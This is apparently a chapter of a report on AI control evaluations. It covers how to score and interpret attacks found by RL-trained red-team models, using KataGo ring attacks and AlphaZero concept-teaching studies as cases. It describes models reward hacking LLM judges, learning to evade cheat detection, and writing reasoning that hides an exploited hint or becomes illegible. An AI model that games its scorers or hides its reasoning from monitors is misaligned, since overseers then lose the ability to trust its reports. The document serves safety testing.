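Programs that check the rules take little compute, and an attacker can't change their results with persuasive text. But they catch only the cheats that somebody anticipated, and strict checks reject some valid attacks, which the attacker then can't learn from. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of checking whether the required personal information was present in 800 queries about attacks. The strictest, which transcribed the text and matched it against the required value, wrongly accepted 5% of the cases where the information was missing and rejected 19% of those where it was present. The most accurate check, a specialised model called Jev, kept both error rates to 3% or less.

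A penalty for cheating can also teach the attacker to cheat in ways that the check doesn't detect. METR has a related concern that future models showing far less bad behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol may simply have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheats during training is therefore only weak evidence that the attacker has stopped cheating.

Using one scorer for training and another for the reported result guards against hacks that work only on the first. A training score that keeps rising while the other stays flat is a clear warning. But scorers tend to make the same mistakes. In Zhou's experiment, judges from other model families also made the errors that training had exploited. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports each judge's accuracy on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. Three of the four judges were right on only 17% to 30% of these replies, compared with 51% to 59%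 overall. Agreement among several judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

A stronger second judge may not help against reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained against reasoning judges (judges that think through an answer before grading it) learned to produce adversarial outputs that also scored well on a widely used benchmark and with the stronger judge the researchers had treated as the gold standard. Where possible, a program that checks what actually happened is a better second scorer, because it is unlikely to make the same errors as a language model.

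A second scorer also has to be independent of the first. Liu and colleagues trained a small model on Opus's verdicts, and it agreed with Opus 92% of the time, presumably including many of the times when Opus was wrong. Jev, which they had not trained on those verdicts, rejected 81% of the 274 false successes. But Jev also accepted only two-thirds of the successes that Opus recorded in the wider data, so the 81% may partly reflect a general tendency to reject successes. The second scorer also loses its independence if testers use its results to decide which version of the attacker to keep.

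Human audits come closest to measuring what testers want to know, but they are slow, so samples are small and often unrepresentative. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that was adjusted until it agreed with human labels on 80% of 15 cases. On the full set of 54, it agreed with them only 52% of the time.

Testers can stretch a small number of human labels further by using them to estimate the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this and says that the confidence interval must reflect uncertainty in the human-labelled sample as well as in the test. Rearranging the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives

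true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR and FPR are, as before, the shares of real successes and of failures that the scorer records as successes.

This correction works badly when real successes are rare. Suppose the measured rate is 6% and TPR is 90%. The true rate is 1.2% if FPR is 5% and 3.4% if FPR is 3%, while an FPR of 7% gives an impossible negative rate. Estimating an FPR of about 5% to within two percentage points would take about 450 human-labelled failures.

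*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the labelled sample may differ from the outputs in the test, and that the checks it proposes would not detect the resulting bias. Such a difference is likely with an RL-trained attacker, because training moves its outputs towards whatever the scorer accepts. Reviewers who labelled the untrained attacker's outputs would therefore have to label a new sample from the fully trained attacker.

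## Interpretability: whether people can understand a learned attack

Reviewers can label a recorded success as valid only if they can follow what happened, and an attack that a model found by trial and reward may be hard to follow. People can understand such an attack to different degrees. They may be able to read what the attacker did step by step, state the strategy that connects the steps well enough to recognise the attack in another setting, or explain why the target failed.

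Testers need to read the attacker's actions to check whether a success is valid. In a coding evaluation, they usually have the code and logs, although a long session may take hours to read. They also need to understand the attacker's strategy to judge whether a deployed model would be likely to think of the attack. If they can't explain why the target failed, they can block the attack they saw, but they can't fix the cause of the failure or predict what will fail next.

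The attack that made KataGo pass too early is only partly understood. Every move is on record, and the plan can be described in one sentence. The patch confirmed that passing caused the losses, but Wang and colleagues could only conjecture why KataGo's network misjudged the board. In 250 games, the network estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The attacker's own network predicted the results almost perfectly, so networks of this kind can evaluate such boards correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training included too few boards like these.

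### Rationales and reasoning text

A person who writes an attack can explain the plan and answer questions about it. Their explanation of why it should work is a hypothesis about the target, and it can be wrong even if the attack succeeds. It is still useful because other people can test it. For example, anyone who knew that the hand-designed poker attack was designed for an opponent who always calls could have predicted that it would do badly against other opponents.

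A language model can write a rationale too, often as a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models produce before they answer. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on making AI agents' decisions auditable, collects earlier findings that this text can mislead. Turpin and colleagues found that it can misreport what led to an answer. Lanham and colleagues found that answers can stay the same when the reasoning is cut short or corrupted. Chen and colleagues found that when RL-trained models exploited a hint, their visible reasoning revealed this less than half of the time. An attacker that succeeded because of a leak in the test environment might therefore give a sensible plan that never mentions the leak.

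Reasoning text can also become unreadable. In the LessWrong forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours*, a commenter quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model released in 2025. The commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in training encouraged it to write like a person, and doubts that the odd text was more efficient. Another LessWrong discussion, *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought*, considers three possibilities: the model doesn't use the gibberish, uses it but could manage with ordinary words, or needs it to perform well. Testers could find out which is true of an attacker by deleting or rewording the text and measuring whether the attack success rate falls.

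These anecdotes and conjectures are weak evidence of how often RL-trained attackers would reason illegibly. The worry is still reasonable, because an attacker rewarded only for success gains nothing by writing clearly. Testers could also reward clear reasoning, but the scorer might then reward explanations that are clear but false.

A red team might also have a trusted model summarise thousands of an attacker's transcripts, which would depend on a weaker model being able to use a stronger model's reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) study this ability in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They expect that safety oversight may come to rely on weak monitors to save money.

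KataGo's attackers were not language models and wrote no reasoning at all, so people had only their games to study.

### How a Go player learned the ring attack

For one strong player, the games were enough. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the attacker's game records and worked out the following plan:

1. Build a small group of stones and lure the program into surrounding it, so that the program's own stones form a ring.
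2. Surround the ring from outside.
3. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger.
4. Meanwhile, secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Using this plan without computer assistance, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, which was then the strongest program available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 search visits per move.

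These wins help address a concern about access error. The learned attacker could run KataGo's network during a game to predict its replies, but Pelrine could not, so the attack doesn't depend on that access. Although finding the attack took a great deal of practice against KataGo, a strong player could copy it with the help of some game records. A deployed model that had read about a weakness in its safeguards might likewise be able to exploit it without practice.

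Reading the games also showed why some attacks failed. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the attacker lost. In all ten, KataGo had formed a ring or come within one stone of forming one. In four of them, the attacker could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but played elsewhere, so KataGo won because of the attacker's mistakes. A control team that read its own failed attacks might find that some safeguards had held for the same reason.

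The expert's reading also suggests why the final attack worked poorly against the earliest version of KataGo. That version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of these happened to save the threatened stones, though it probably hadn't detected the trap.

### What the experts could not explain

The expert followed the attack's development by sampling five games against each of four versions of KataGo at regular intervals during training. Early on, the attacker was beating the oldest version, but the expert found no consistent strategy that people could understand. After about 220 million training steps, the attacker was reliably trapping large groups that had almost run out of liberties, the adjacent empty points that keep stones from being captured. By about 270 million steps, it mostly used the ring attack. In this case, longer training made the attack easier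 to understand as well as stronger, so testers who stop at the first successes could end up with an attack that is harder to explain.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs evaluate groups of stones that form a ring poorly because these groups are rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the ring but had almost no effect on the score, the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently, so the ring itself seems to cause the error.

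They then looked inside the network and found that in layer 26 of about 40, a few channels (sets of values covering the whole board) differed strongly between boards with and without a ring. The difference disappeared when the ring was already broken on both boards. KataGo's defensive training had changed the same channels. However, the networks with and without defensive training began to differ in earlier layers, so the cause may lie there. Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the layer-26 channels as a possible repair, which would also test whether those channels are responsible.

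After the transformer experiment ruled out KataGo's network design as the cause, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely candidate. A program that plays only against copies of itself might learn a way of judging groups that fails on rings, because its opponent would not exploit the error. They did not test this explanation.

The attack in which KataGo gives away two stones is also easy to describe but hard to explain, because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that the repetition rule forbids, and giving away the stones would not benefit KataGo even without that rule.

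KataGo's developers knew the attack's strategy but not why it worked, and this knowledge helped them stop the existing attacker but not the retrained ones. Knowing the strategy seems to be enough for human players to defend against the attack, since Tseng and colleagues say the defense is easy to explain to novices.

The strategy did help with one prediction. When KataGo searched more, the attacker seemed to the expert to set its traps earlier. Wang and colleagues checked this in 25 of the attacker's wins at each of two levels of search. On average, KataGo's last chance to save the game came 6.4 moves before the capture at the lower level and 8.4 moves before it at the higher level. If attackers can respond to deeper search by setting traps earlier, more search alone is unlikely to remove the weakness. In five positions from other games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

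### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The attack Pelrine studied had a simple plan. A chess experiment tested whether people can also learn subtler ideas from a program. AlphaZero trained without human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that its network contained many concepts human players use. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for concepts people didn't already have.

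They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it had considered and rejected. Let z be the list of the network's internal values after a given move. Schut and colleagues looked for a list of weights v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected) at each step

Each such v is a candidate concept, something that the preferred line has more of than the rejected ones. For concepts about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The first check kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second check removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could represent them about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

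Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on 13 of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, without being told what the concepts were, and afterwards tried new puzzles based on the same ones.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before studying | Puzzles solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
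| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported. Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may simply have taught the players to expect counterintuitive moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated positions would have helped to rule this out, but the study didn't include one.

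Even after the training, nobody could fully state what the players had learned. The method used by Schut and colleagues produces examples of a concept but no written description. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn later makes a queen sacrifice work. That explains this position well enough, but Schut and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the puzzle has in common with others based on the same concept.

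*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a longer preprint, describes a concept that one player apparently failed to learn. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but rejected AlphaZero's move in a similar puzzle afterwards. The preprint also reports that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

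So people can sometimes apply an idea they can't put into words, and they can consider the right idea without trusting it. Ordinary reviewers would probably learn less from a handful of examples than these players did. A control team would also need to describe an attack, not just repeat it, because the engineers fixing the safeguards need a description they can work from.

### Whether an unexplained success counts

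If a learned attack works but nobody can explain it, one view is that its success still proves a weakness exists. The opposing view is that testers should not trust or use the result until someone has explained it.

The first view is right about the attack success rate if the scorer is sound. If a program runs the finished code in a copy of the real system and confirms that the backdoor works, the safeguards failed in that run, even if the attacker's choices were puzzling. Similarly, someone who had never noticed the rings could have counted the ring attack's wins. An unexplained success of this kind is reason enough to delay a deployment, and the developer can repeat the attack as a test after changing the safeguards.

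The opposing view is still persuasive on realism and repairs, which depend on knowing the strategy and the cause. Without that knowledge, repeating the test would show only whether a repair had stopped that attack.

If the scorer might be wrong, testers shouldn't count an unexplained success as proof of a weakness. The passing attack's wins, for example, were open to dispute, but only someone who understood how it won could see that.

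Suppose a judge model records 100 successes in 1,000 runs. Reviewers confirm 48, reject 12 and can't understand the other 40. The valid success rate is between 4.8%, if none of the 40 is valid, and 8.8%, if all of them are. Testers should report this range rather than assume that 80% of the 40 are valid, as with the 60 clear cases, which would give 8%. RL reinforces outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, and these may be unusually hard to understand, so the 40 may include a smaller share of valid successes.

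Running the code could resolve the 40 cases by showing which backdoors work, even if the attacker's reasons remain unknown. For the attack success rate, a better check of the outcome is therefore more urgent than an explanation of the attack, and probably takes less work.

### Replication, simplification and grouping

Pelrine's games suggest a demanding test of whether people understand a strategy. A control team member could study the learned attacker's transcripts, write its strategy as ordinary instructions, and give them to a model without attack training. If the learned attacker succeeds on 30% of new tasks and the model following the instructions succeeds on 28%, the instructions capture most of what makes the attack work. If that model succeeds on only 10%, the instructions may leave out something important, or the model may lack the skill to follow them, so a failed replication doesn't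 show that the original attack was invalid. The method also takes an expert's time, so testers can use it on only a few attacks.

Simplification means removing or changing parts of an attack to find out which ones matter. Wang and colleagues did this when they changed a stone to break a ring. A control team could remove one of the attacker's actions at a time and rerun the rest. Much of this can be automated, but each version needs many runs if the target's responses vary. Testing a 20-action attack 50 times without each action takes 1,000 runs. Removing one action at a time can also mislead. If either of two actions is enough for the attack to work, removing just one makes no difference, so both look unnecessary.

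Grouping similar attacks leaves people less to read and can reveal a shared weakness. Tseng and colleagues found that most of the reliable attacks on KataGo belonged to the ring family. They also took an early version of an attacker, from before it had learned the ring attack, and trained it against the defender that had been through nine rounds of training. It too learned a ring attack, and it won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits. Attackers with different starting points learned the same kind of attack, which is good evidence that the weakness is general.

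However, attacks that look similar to people may be different to the target. The ring attacks varied in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but Tseng and colleagues' defenders learned to handle one variation and then lost to the next. A developer who repairs a weakness using some attacks from a family should therefore test the repair on others from the same family.
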